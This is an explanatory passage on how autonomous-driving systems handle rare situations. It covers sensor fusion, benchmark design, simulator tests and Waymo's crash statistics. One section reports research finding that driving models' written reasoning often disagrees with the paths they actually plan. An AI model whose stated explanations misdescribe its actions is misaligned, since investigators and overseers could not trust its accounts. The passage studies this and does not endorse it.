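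This takes half a second for five frames at ten frames a second, and a car at 45 mph travels 10 metres in that time. The car can reduce the trade-off by responding gradually, easing off the accelerator after one or two flagged frames and braking hard only after several, so that a false alarm slows it only a little.

Tracking also works only if the software recognises an object as the same thing from one frame to the next. Uber's software failed to do this in Tempe because it discarded the object's tracking history each time it assigned a new label.

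The assumption of independence is weak because many false alarms have a lasting cause, such as a patch of fresh tar or the shadow of a bridge. A detector that mistakes the tar for an object in one frame will probably do so in the next four. If one-tenth of the false alarms are of this kind, 0.5% of the groups contain something that the detector mistakes for an object in every frame. Those groups alone would produce 50,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 500 would be real. Ten more frames from the same camera would hardly help, though a view from a different angle might.

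A second sensor helps because it tends to fail for different reasons. Lidar supplies its own light, so it avoids the false alarms that shadows cause in a camera, and it measures height, so a patch of tar registers as flat. If camera and lidar each had the error rates of the original example, and their errors were independent, both would falsely flag the same frame only 0.25% of the time. Using single frames alone, about one joint alarm in 280 would be real. If each sensor also had to meet the rule of four frames in five, false alarms would practically vanish.

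That last result is too optimistic, because the two sensors share some weaknesses. Heavy rain and spray degrade both. If engineers trained both detectors on the same drives, both may be weak on the same kinds of object. Misses can coincide as well. A thin dark chain, for example, is hard for both a camera and lidar to detect. Requiring both sensors to agree causes more misses, because a real object then goes undetected if either sensor misses it. With the same figures, the pair catches 90% of the unknown objects instead of 95%. It is safer to accept a strong signal from one sensor on its own and require agreement only when the signals are weak.

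Two complete systems in one car can also interfere with each other. The Volvo that Uber converted came with its own emergency braking, which used radar and a camera. Uber's software switched off Volvo's system whenever the software was driving, partly because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals. The brakes also had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how the woman might have walked, and its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real odds of avoiding her were probably lower. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority, and left both systems on.

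## Tests on unseen places and unseen events

A driving model may do well on a test because it has learned to drive or because it trained on very similar scenes. The road-anomaly benchmarks guard against this overlap fairly well, but they score only the labels a model assigns. Researchers have to score the driving itself to find out whether a system can cope with a place or an event that is new to it.

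### What a fair test needs

The tests must use types of situations that are absent from the training data. If a model has trained on ten thousand clips of coned-off lanes, testing it on a thousand new ones does not show how it handles a new kind of event.

A fair test also includes familiar situations that match the unfamiliar ones. Suppose a model completes 55% of its routes when unfamiliar obstacles block the way. If it completes 95% of the same routes with familiar obstacles, the unfamiliarity causes most of its failures. If it completes only 60%, most of its failures come from poor driving in general, and the unfamiliarity adds few.

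The score must depend on what the car does. A car approaching a stack of hay bales should pass if it stops and fail if it drives into them, whether its model labels the bales correctly or mistakes them for a lorry.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) comes closest to meeting all three conditions, though only in a simulator. Its rules forbid training on the test scenes but allow models already trained on large collections of internet images, because nobody could trace everything in those collections. The larger tests on real recordings meet the second condition less well, because a real event has no matching version without the strange thing.

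### Open-loop and closed-loop scores

In an open-loop test, testers give a model a recorded scene and compare the path it plans for the next few seconds with a reference, usually the path the human driver took. The plan has no effect on the recording. In a closed-loop test, like the one with the ROADWork scenes, the model's decisions determine where the car goes.

Open-loop tests are easy to run and can use real camera images, but the usual score, the average distance from the human driver's path, can rank a worse plan above a better one. Suppose a mattress lay in the lane and the human driver passed two metres to the left of it. A plan to pass two metres to the right is four metres from the human's path, while a plan to drive straight over the mattress is only two metres away and so gets the better score.

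Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a similar mismatch in practice in *WOD-E2E*, a collection of rare driving scenes that Waymo released to outside researchers. Across 19 entries to their competition, the distance between a planned path and the human driver's path agreed only loosely with human raters' scores for the plan. One entry, WayNet, was among the closest to the human paths but was rated much lower than most others. Xu, Lin and colleagues also cite earlier studies of the nuScenes dataset in which continuing the car's recent motion, without camera images, gave strong results.

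Open-loop tests also miss errors that build up, because each new question starts from where the human driver was, not from where the model's earlier choices would have taken the car. In *SteerVLA*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe such errors in their own model. If it changes lanes too early, it may end up in a position that its training data hardly covers and then fail to recover.

Closed-loop scores can also mislead because a simulator can pause while a slow model computes. SteerVLA takes 2.51 seconds to compute a decision, yet it makes 20 decisions per simulated second, which is possible only if simulated time stops while it computes. A real car at 30 mph would travel about 34 metres in those 2.51 seconds. Gao and colleagues say they did not try to make the model faster, because they ran the driving tests entirely in simulation.

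Better-designed open-loop scores match closed-loop results more closely, but still not fully. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* introduces a score that allows several acceptable paths per scene and compares it with closed-loop results from the same simulated drives. The correlation was 0.59, against −0.45 for plain distance error (negative because a larger error should mean worse driving). Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in closed-loop results that each measure accounts for, which is about 35% for the new score and 20% for distance error.

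### New towns and new countries

The early controlled results on unseen places come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. *CARLA* (2017) tested three systems in the town where they had trained, in new weather, and in a second town with different textures and 3D models. New weather was easier than a new town. According to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), the paper's end-to-end system completed 83% of its drives among traffic in the familiar town, 82% in new weather there, and 38% in the new town.

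By 2019 the best system in the survey completed 99% of its drives in the second town, but unseen towns were still a problem. With one training town and one test town, researchers can gradually adapt their methods to the difference between the two, even if no model trains on the second.

Agents failed again when the unseen town differed more from the training town. In *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019), an agent trained in a single simulated American town did very poorly in an unseen European one, where the traffic lights, among other things, looked different. The researchers then trained another agent in three towns, one with European traffic lights and two with American ones, and recommended this mixture. The two agents did about equally well in an unseen American town, so the extra towns helped mainly where they added a kind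 of street that was missing from the first agent's training.

Real streets vary much more than simulated towns do. The India Driving Dataset of 2019 collects labelled street images from roads with weak lane markings and mixed traffic, which European datasets of the time hardly covered. Like the anomaly benchmarks, it mainly tests how well a model labels images, so a good result would show that the model can recognise an auto-rickshaw but not that it can merge in front of one.

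Newer experiments train a planner on one dataset and test it on another. *nuReasoning* trained a planner on NAVSIM, a benchmark drawn from mostly ordinary city driving, and tested it on a new dataset of difficult American clips. The planner scored 52.63 out of 100, compared with 64.98 when it was trained on clips from the new dataset. A planner trained on the difficult clips scored 72.73 on NAVSIM, compared with 81.95 for one trained on NAVSIM. These drops of about 12 and 9 points are substantial, but they do not measure the effect of geography alone, because the datasets also differ in sensors and in the kind of driving.

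Waymo's collection includes several cities that appear only in the test set, which is good design. But Xu and colleagues discuss only overall scores that mix those cities with familiar ones, so the scores don't show how new cities affect performance. The nuReasoning clips come from four American cities, and its researchers warn that this does not establish that a model would work worldwide.

By the time a company launches driverless cars in a new city, it has normally mapped the streets and tested on them. The launch therefore shows that the company could get its cars ready for that city, but not how the software would have coped without preparation. To measure generalisation, an outsider would need to compare results from the first drives in the new city, with unchanged software, with results from similar streets in a familiar one.

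### Rare events in recorded drives

Waymo built its dataset by searching its own driving logs for events such as furniture and animals on the road, flooding, emergency vehicles blocking the way, and people in uniform directing traffic. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles of possible rare events, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the batch. The dataset has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each. Many of the events it searched for resemble the situations behind Waymo's safety recalls, but the models that Xu and colleagues tested were entries from outside Waymo and a simplified baseline, so the scores do not measure how Waymo's robotaxis drive.

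To judge the models' plans, trained raters chose three possible paths at the critical moment of each clip. They marked each path from 0 to 10 and took off points for danger, illegality, late reactions, needless braking and inefficiency. A plan earns the mark of a path that it matches within a tolerance. At 25 mph or more, the tolerance three seconds ahead is one metre sideways and four metres lengthways. Beyond it, the score drops steeply:

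score = raters' mark × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here d is the deviation divided by the tolerance. A plan that runs 1.3 metres to the side of a path with a mark of 10 therefore scores about 5. The test takes the best match among the three paths and averages the results at three and five seconds.

This method deals with the mattress, because raters can approve of both ways around it. However, it is lenient toward bad plans. No plan scores less than 4, even one that turns right where all three rated paths turn left. The best entry that Xu and colleagues describe, a vision-language model called Poutine, scored 7.986. If every plan had scored either 10 or 4, that average would mean that about one plan in three scored 4. The real spread is surely less extreme, but the average does not show how many plans were dangerous. Xu and colleagues also give no score for a human driver, so their results do not show how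 far 7.986 is from competent driving.

KITScenes LongTail, the dataset used in the work on models whose driving doesn't match their stated reasoning, is smaller and more strictly scored. Its 1,000 scenarios include road closures, accidents, work zones, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. A plan scores up to 10 points if it is close to the expert driver's, up to 7 if its speed is wrong, and up to 4 if its path is reasonable but doesn't follow the navigation instruction. Leaving the road scores 1 point and crashing scores 0. The best model tested, Nvidia's Alpamayo 2, averaged 5.06. It is a vision-language-action model, which takes images and text as input and outputs driving actions, here with a written explanation.

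The nuReasoning score works differently again:

score = collision mark × road mark × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × likeness to the human driver)

Because of the multiplication, a plan that causes a crash or leaves the road loses most or all of its points, however smooth it is. The researchers give the largest weight to similarity to the human driver because they consider the recorded drive the best available guide in an unusual situation. This brings back some of the mattress problem, but a plan can no longer make up for a collision by being human-like.

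| Dataset | Size | Best score | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E | 4,021 clips | 7.986, on a scale from 4 to 10 | No score for human drivers |
| KITScenes LongTail | 1,000 scenarios | 5.06, on a scale from 0 to 10 | The expert's path defines the top category |
| nuReasoning | 20,000 clips | 73.09, on a scale from 0 to 100 | The recorded drive sets the mark for likeness |

The three scores are not comparable. All three tests are also open-loop, so none shows whether a car could recover from a bad start.

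### Models that ignore their own reasons

Some driving models generate written reasoning before they plan a path. In principle, engineers can use it to check whether the model interpreted a scene correctly, but the check only works if the car then drives as the reasoning describes.

A model's written reasoning often does not match the path it plans. In one example from the KITScenes work, a model writes that the right side of its lane is closed and that it will slow down and steer slightly left, then plans a path straight ahead at the same speed. The researchers counted such cases with a small language program that extracts steering and acceleration from the text and compares them with the planned path. Depending on the model, the text and the path disagreed at least once in 50% to 97% of the scenarios. Asking the general-purpose models to reason in Spanish or Chinese made little difference.

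A typical explanation is partly right about what the car will do, but those percentages count a whole scenario as a failure if even one action doesn't match. The researchers compare four steering and acceleration actions in each scenario. For one of the more consistent models, 77% of the individual actions matched. If mismatches were independent, all four actions would match 35% of the time (0.77⁴), which is close to the 39% that the researchers measured for that model.

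Most models' written reasons were better than their driving. When the researchers used a simple model of how a car moves to turn the written actions into a path, the average score rose for eight of the ten models. They conclude that these models plan well but carry out the plan badly. The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, the two models that drove best in the test. Their own paths scored higher than the paths built from their written actions, so forcing them to follow those actions would have made their driving worse.

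The explanations seem to have little influence on the planned path. When the researchers removed the reasoning from four of the models, three improved slightly and one got slightly worse. When they made the two Alpamayo models write nonsense, the planned paths remained largely sensible. Such an explanation would therefore give a crash investigator only weak evidence of why the car did what it did.

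The *nuReasoning* experiments gave a similar result, and suggest that written reasons may be more useful in training than while driving. A planner trained on explanations of the right decision scored 70.91, compared with 64.98 for one trained only on paths. A version that also wrote out its reasons while driving did no better, scoring 70.23, and took 1.7 seconds per decision instead of 0.2. At 30 mph, a car travels about 23 metres in 1.7 seconds and 3 metres in 0.2.

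### Strange obstacles on matched routes

Fail2Drive measures how much worse models drive in unfamiliar situations, and it does so more directly than the recorded tests. Gerstenecker and colleagues built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. The two routes in each pair have the same location and traffic and differ in only one thing. For example, an animal crosses the road instead of a pedestrian, or an unfamiliar object blocks the lane instead of a familiar one. Some changes, such as a traffic cone in the next lane, should not affect the car's driving, and they reveal models that have learned to change lanes whenever a cone appears.

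The table gives the share of routes that each model completed successfully, averaged over three runs.

| Model | What it receives | Ordinary routes | Altered routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras, language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
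| SimLingo | One camera, language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

The average relative drop for these seven models is 22.8%. A typical model completed 63% of the ordinary routes and 48% of the altered ones. A program with hand-written rules and exact knowledge of every object completed 95.3% of the altered routes, which shows that they were drivable. Its designers had extended it to cover the new scenes, so its result does not measure generalisation.

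The most damaging changes required a different kind of behaviour, such as staying behind people walking in the road or waiting at a complete blockage. On those routes, a combined score for driving quality and success fell by an average of 53.6% across the four strongest models. Better sensors would not have helped in two cases. PlanT's score fell by 69.5% when lorries, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, even though it received the exact position of every obstacle, and TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to drive on at full speed.

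In the most extreme test, a wall blocks the road, and in four of five cases it has a full-size picture of a road on it. All four strong models went from nearly perfect scores to zero. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the picture. TransFuser++ also hit the wall, even though it has lidar, which can detect a wall regardless of what is pictured on it. Few drivers will ever meet such a wall, but the test shows that a model can have a sensor that detects an obstacle without having learned to use it to avoid a crash.

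Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, tested driving planners on unusual human behavior instead of unusual objects. They placed road users controlled by a language model in more than 230 simulated scenes and gave each a role and instructions. A person might move a cone, climb into a vehicle or direct traffic as a police officer. The planners received a description of the scene instead of camera images, and the learned planners had trained only on standard data.

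On the scenes that mainly test collision avoidance, the best planner scored 0.651 out of 1. Like the best planner in the ROADWork simulations, it combines a learned part with hand-written rules. The Diffusion Planner, which is purely learned, made the most progress, but its safety score of 0.425 lowered its total to 0.373. To save computing time, Gu and colleagues replayed the simulated people's movements in these scenes, so a pedestrian could not step back from a car that came too close.

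In the scenes with police officers and other social cues, the simulated people did react. Adding a language model to a simple rule-based planner raised its total score only from 0.353 to 0.389. A more cautious version, which could decide to stop, cut the penalty for breaking scene-specific rules from 0.561 to 0.146 but made so little progress that its total score fell to 0.309. Waymo's cars faced the same trade-off between caution and progress during San Francisco's power cut.

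### Were the construction routes new?

On ten simulated construction routes, SteerVLA scored 96.50 out of 100, while its strongest rival, SimLingo, scored 62.66. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. With ten routes, a complete failure on one lowers the overall score by 10 points, so the gap is equivalent to three or four failed routes.

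SteerVLA splits the work between two vision-language models. One writes a short instruction based on the scene, such as to slow down and adjust slightly to the right, and the other turns the instruction into a path. The training labels are more detailed than SimLingo's and describe how sharply or cautiously the car moves. Across all 220 scenarios in Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in the CARLA simulator, the two-part design raised the score from 85.94 to 88.81, and the more detailed labels raised it to 90.71. However, SteerVLA did slightly worse than SimLingo with jaywalking pedestrians, scoring 95 against 100.

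Both models were probably trained on construction zones. Gao and colleagues chose 11 of the benchmark's scenario types as their rare set because they considered those types rare in driving generally, not because the training data lacked them. They trained on the SimLingo dataset, which comes from the same simulator as the benchmark, and one of their example detailed labels is an instruction to steer slightly left "to avoid the construction site". Gerstenecker and colleagues also point out that models in CARLA are usually trained and tested on the same scenarios.

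The figure of 96.50 is therefore good evidence that SteerVLA handles a known type of simulated work zone better than SimLingo does, but poor evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar type. Unfamiliar conditions can make a large difference. SimLingo scores about 85 on Bench2Drive, but its success rate fell by nearly a third on the altered routes of Fail2Drive. SteerVLA was not among the seven models tested on Fail2Drive, and testing it there would answer much of the question.

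### Does safety depend on the training data?

Sceptics hold that a driving system is safe only in situations similar to its training data, however skilled it becomes. Developers expect vision-language-action models and simulators to close this gap. Models such as Alpamayo should apply general knowledge of the world to scenes that no fleet has recorded, and simulators such as the Waymo World Model should generate rare events in any quantity for training and testing.

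The developers' best evidence is the performance of models that were never trained to drive. On KITScenes, the general-purpose model Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 4.18 and a version of Gemini for robots scored 4.40, while UniAD, an established driving network, scored 3.29. Any knowledge the Gemini models have of closed roads and accidents must have come largely from sources other than driving training. The KITScenes researchers conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare events. Three of the four driving models in their comparison fit that conclusion, but the fourth, AutoVLA, scored only 3.13. Written reasoning need not be the cause of the successful models' scores, since they may also have had more or better training data. Their reasoning has only a weak influence on the path, which makes other explanations more likely.

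The sceptics' best argument comes from two independent tests of Alpamayo 1.5, which ranked lower against rivals that had trained on similar scenes. On KITScenes, neither Alpamayo 1.5 nor the rival driving models had trained on the new scenes, and it came second only to its own successor. On nuReasoning, the rivals had trained on clips from the same collection and Alpamayo 1.5 had not. It scored 50.45, below all of them, including older models such as UniAD, which scored 55.65.

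The comparison looks less bad for Alpamayo when the parts of the score are considered separately. Alpamayo scored 90.26 for avoiding collisions and 86.13 for staying on the road, about as well as several rivals. It lost most of its points on similarity to the human driver, where it scored 33.79 and UniAD scored 48.80. Some of that loss may reflect a different but acceptable style of driving. Closeness to the training data clearly affected the score, but this test gives little sign that it affected safety.

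Training on more rare examples seems to help, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. When nuReasoning limited work zones to 20% of the training clips, the planner's score fell from 73.09 to 68.12. Removing those clips also shrank the training set, so part of the drop may have come from having less data overall. At Waymo, adding the rare clips to a simple model's training data raised its score on an internal test only from 7.14 to 7.22.

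Xu and colleagues suggest that models with written reasoning make better use of extra datasets because they can learn general rules that do not depend on how a street looks. Their own results fit this poorly. HMVLM, which trained only on the Waymo clips, scored higher (7.736) than AutoVLA (7.556), which also trained on two other datasets. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison neither supports nor refutes the idea.

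The nuReasoning researchers tested how well a planner trained with written explanations transfers to NAVSIM, but they give no result for the same planner trained without the explanations. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether explanations help a model in unfamiliar surroundings or only improve its performance on clips like those it was trained on.

On present evidence, the sceptics are right that driving models perform a good deal worse away from their training data, and that including a language model does not prevent this. SimLingo includes one and lost more performance than most. Orion also includes one and lost the least, but it completed only about half of the ordinary routes. These results do not show that the gap is permanent. Research models train on far less driving than a robotaxi company collects, and the companies do not publish matched tests of their own software.

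### From the simulator to the road

Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over directly to real roads. CARLA's images look artificial, and a camera-based model that fails there might do better or worse with real ones. But PlanT does not use images, so poor graphics cannot explain why it drove into blocked roads. It more likely failed because it had learned to rely on obstacles having certain sizes and positions, and a model trained on real roads could learn to do the same.

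As with sign tests, a failure in simulation is usually more informative than a success. A planner that hits a stationary lorry despite being given its exact position has a fault that would probably matter on a street too. Avoiding the lorry is weaker evidence because the simulated task is easier than the real one, with no dirty lenses, wet brakes or drivers who behave in ways nobody programmed.

Simulated people also need to be checked for realism. In the scenes by Gu and colleagues, the people who follow a language model's instructions carried out the intended behaviour 89% of the time on tasks that the researchers could check automatically. However, they move at about 2 metres per second on average, compared with just under 1 metre per second in the real recordings. If a planner collides with a pedestrian who moves twice as fast as usual, the planner may be unsafe, or the pedestrian's behaviour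 may be unrealistic.

SteerVLA's results on real recordings do not settle whether its skill in work zones carries over to real roads. Gao and colleagues trained a version with larger language models on nuScenes, a set of recordings of mostly ordinary driving. Its planned paths lay 0.40 metres from the human driver's on average, close to the best earlier result of 0.37. The test was open-loop, meaning the car never followed the planned paths, and the version was not the one tested in work zones.

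A company could check its simulator against events its cars have already met many times. It could recreate a thousand real encounters with coned-off lanes, run the software version the cars were using, and see whether the simulated cars go wrong as often as the real ones did and at the same cones. If real cars entered the closed lane in 1% of encounters and simulated ones in 0.1%, the simulated rate would be ten times too low. If the results matched, that would justify some trust in the simulator's results for new arrangements of cones, but much less in those for flood water, which depend on how the simulator models reflections and tyre grip.

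## What the crash record shows about rare situations

Crash statistics come from real streets, so they avoid the doubts about simulators. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. This is the strongest evidence for driverless cars, but most of it concerns common dangers.

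### Waymo against human drivers

The table covers the 271.3 million miles. Waymo publishes the reductions and some of the counts, and the other counts are calculated from its figures.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 19 |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 5.6 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 5.5 |
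| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 13 |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 7 |

Waymo takes the data on its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of every company with driverless cars. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and estimates of the miles driven in the same counties. It leaves out freeways, and it gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

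Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises its figure for human drivers' injury crashes to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human figures for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which if anything favours the human drivers.

The figure for serious injuries is based on only three crashes. By the usual statistical formula for small counts, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo needs a police report to classify an injury as serious and marks a case as "unknown" when it has not obtained one in time, so the count could still rise.

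Press reports have applied the claim that Waymo has "13 times fewer" crashes to different kinds of crash. It was roughly correct for crashes with serious or fatal injuries when the fleet had driven 170 million miles and Waymo reported 92% fewer of them, or about 12.5 times fewer. In the data through June 2026, there are about 19 times fewer of those crashes and 13 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. The claim has never been correct for injury crashes in general.

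### What outsiders make of the figures

Waymo's researchers made this comparison themselves. They describe their methods in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and the company publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculation. Peer reviewers examined the papers but not each later update of the figures. Waymo's page quotes David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, who praises the company for making the data public but does not vouch for the results.

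The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The second comparison matters because Waymo's cars are newer than most, so better brakes or driver assistance could have explained part of the first result. The study uses different data from the crash comparison but is not fully independent of Waymo.

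Outside commentators disagree about how much the crash record proves. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, compared the record in The New York Times to a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment clearly works. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) replied that the cars must drive far more miles before anyone can trust the trend. Slotkin has the better case on injuries, since chance cannot plausibly explain 183 crashes where about 1,024 were expected.

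The sceptics are right that driverless cars have not driven far enough to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman says human drivers average roughly one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles would bring about 2.7 deaths. A fleet only as safe as the average human driver would still have a 7% chance of causing none, so even a record with no deaths would not meet the usual standard of proof. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

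### How an average can hide a weakness

Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars were unable to handle many of the challenges that people meet in a lifetime of driving. Its examples are pedestrians who appear from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights. The argument works well for these because a fleet that drives millions of miles a week meets them all the time. It works less well for rare situations, which contribute little to the average:

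crash rate = sum, over all situations, of (encounters per million miles × chance of a crash per encounter)

A fault that affects Waymo's cars only in a rare situation could go unnoticed in their average crash rate, even if it often causes injuries. Suppose the situation arises once in 10 million miles, and the fault causes half of those encounters to end in an injury. This would add 0.05 injury crashes per million miles, raising Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.72. The rate for human drivers is 3.77, so Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 81%.

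A very severe weakness would be easier to notice. If half of those encounters caused a serious injury, this situation alone would have led to about 13 serious-injury crashes over the 271 million miles, whereas Waymo had about three from all causes.

Most of Waymo's advantage over human drivers comes from ordinary traffic. Collisions between vehicles at junctions account for nearly half of the difference in injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 15 of these crashes, where human drivers would have had 404. A driverless car should do well at junctions because it never gets tired or looks at a phone, but that is of limited use when it has to work out what a row of cones means.

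The average also pools every software version that Waymo has used, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. But the software release behind the 2025 school bus defect was in wide use for only about nine weeks, so even a fault that caused injuries might not have noticeably changed an average covering years of driving.

### Seventeen encounters without a crash

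A safe record in a rare situation proves less than it seems to. If a situation arises once in 10 million miles, then 170 million miles hold about 17 encounters. Suppose that none of them ended in a crash. If the chance of a crash in each encounter is p, and the encounters are independent, the chance of n safe ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

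highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 17 encounters, the formula gives about 16%. A car that crashed in nearly one encounter in six would still have a 5% chance of getting through all 17 without crashing. The rule of thumb for the school buses, 3 ÷ n, approximates this formula.

The 16% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. The limit falls slowly as the cars drive more miles. At 271 million miles, the fleet would have had about 27 encounters, and the limit would be 10.5% if none had led to a crash. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 encounters without a crash, or 3 billion miles, which is 14 years of driving at four million miles a week. A single crash among the first 17 encounters would raise the limit to about 25%.

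The calculation also holds only if the failure rate stays the same throughout. If Waymo changes the software after the tenth encounter, only the last seven are direct evidence about the new version, and seven safe encounters are compatible with a failure rate as high as 35%. Engineers can add evidence from simulation, as Waymo does before it releases software.

Nobody knows how often human drivers crash in a situation that a driver would meet once in several lifetimes, so a limit of 16% does not show that the car is worse than a person.

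### Koopman's long-tail arithmetic

A fleet meets many kinds of rare situation, and the number of kinds determines how much engineers gain by teaching cars to handle them one at a time. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles.

Suppose driverless cars meet a surprise once every million miles on average. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, engineers will meet every kind about ten times in a billion miles of testing and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the same testing will reveal only about 1% of them, and fixing those will raise the average distance between surprises to just 1.01 million miles.

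The same reasoning applies to less extreme numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of surprise, each of which arises once in 100 million miles:

surprises per mile = 1,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 1 in 100,000

If surprising situations came up once every 100,000 miles on average, a driver who covers 10,000 miles a year would meet one every ten years, and a fleet that drives four million miles a week would meet 40 a week. If the fleet's engineers fixed ten kinds, they would remove 1% of the surprises, and the average distance between surprises would rise from 100,000 miles to about 101,000.

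Over 271 million miles, a large fleet would meet each kind 2.7 times on average and miss only about 7% of the kinds. A company that fixed how its cars handled each kind the first time it appeared would have nearly finished. In Koopman's scenario of 100,000 kinds, the same mileage would reveal fewer than 0.3% of them. The result therefore depends on how rare the individual kinds are, which nobody has measured. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the real world.

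Counting the kinds of surprise is difficult even in principle, because many are new combinations of ordinary things. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go, but if the person is a road worker holding a portable sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round.

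For simplicity, the example assumes that every kind of surprise is equally common and equally dangerous, that surprises arrive independently, and that each repair works, causes no new fault and covers only one kind. If the ten most common kinds made up 30% of all surprises, fixing them would remove 30% instead of 1%.

A shared cause, such as a power cut, produces many surprises at once, so an average of 40 a week may mean many quiet weeks and one evening with a very large number. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, discuss a strategy of watching for near misses and fixing each problem before a similar one causes harm. They point out that the strategy has to allow for such correlated events, which may leave no time between the first warning and the harm.

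The outlook is much better if one fix works for many kinds of rare situation. If slowing down when unsure is enough to deal with 300 of the 1,000 kinds, that one change removes 30% of the surprises. Olson of May Mobility hopes for a similar benefit from software that reasons about people, and he told Tech Brew that this would need much less data than memorising cases. Koopman regards remote assistance as the general fix that companies already use. But he warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in the situations it has not learned to handle, so the car may not request help.

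The crash record also limits how dangerous rare situations as a whole can have been so far. In the example with 1,000 kinds, the fleet would have met about 2,700 surprises in 271 million miles. Even if surprises had caused all 183 of Waymo's injury crashes, at least 93% of them would have ended without an injury. This is evidence in Waymo's favour, and it does not require a list of the kinds. It covers only the surprises that the cars met, with remote assistance available, in the places and weather where Waymo let them drive.

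### What crash counts leave out

A car can handle a situation badly without hitting anything. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses, but this didn't add to the company's crash rate because none of the incidents ended in a collision. The cars that stalled and blocked traffic during San Francisco's power cut didn't add to it either, unless another vehicle ran into one.

Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car while the car is in use. If a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the crash does not count. The human benchmark uses the same rule, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but a fleet that tends to stop in awkward places could cause more of these crashes than human drivers do. Neither set of figures includes delays, such as a patient waiting for a blocked ambulance.

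The record also contains nothing about situations outside the cars' operational design domain (ODD). Waymo's five areas get little or no snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars entered closed lanes. When Waymo suspends service because of floods, its cars add no miles, but the human benchmark still includes crashes by people who keep driving. This probably has little effect on the average because such storms are rare, but the comparison cannot show how the cars would have handled the water.

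### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, ran between it and the large SUV ahead, and crossed into the Waymo car's path. The car was travelling at 17 mph when she crossed into its path. It braked and hit her with the right side of its front. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

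Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that its car "braked hard" and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting the child. Waymo also said that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model. Much of Waymo's safety research uses a model of this kind, which assumes an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger.

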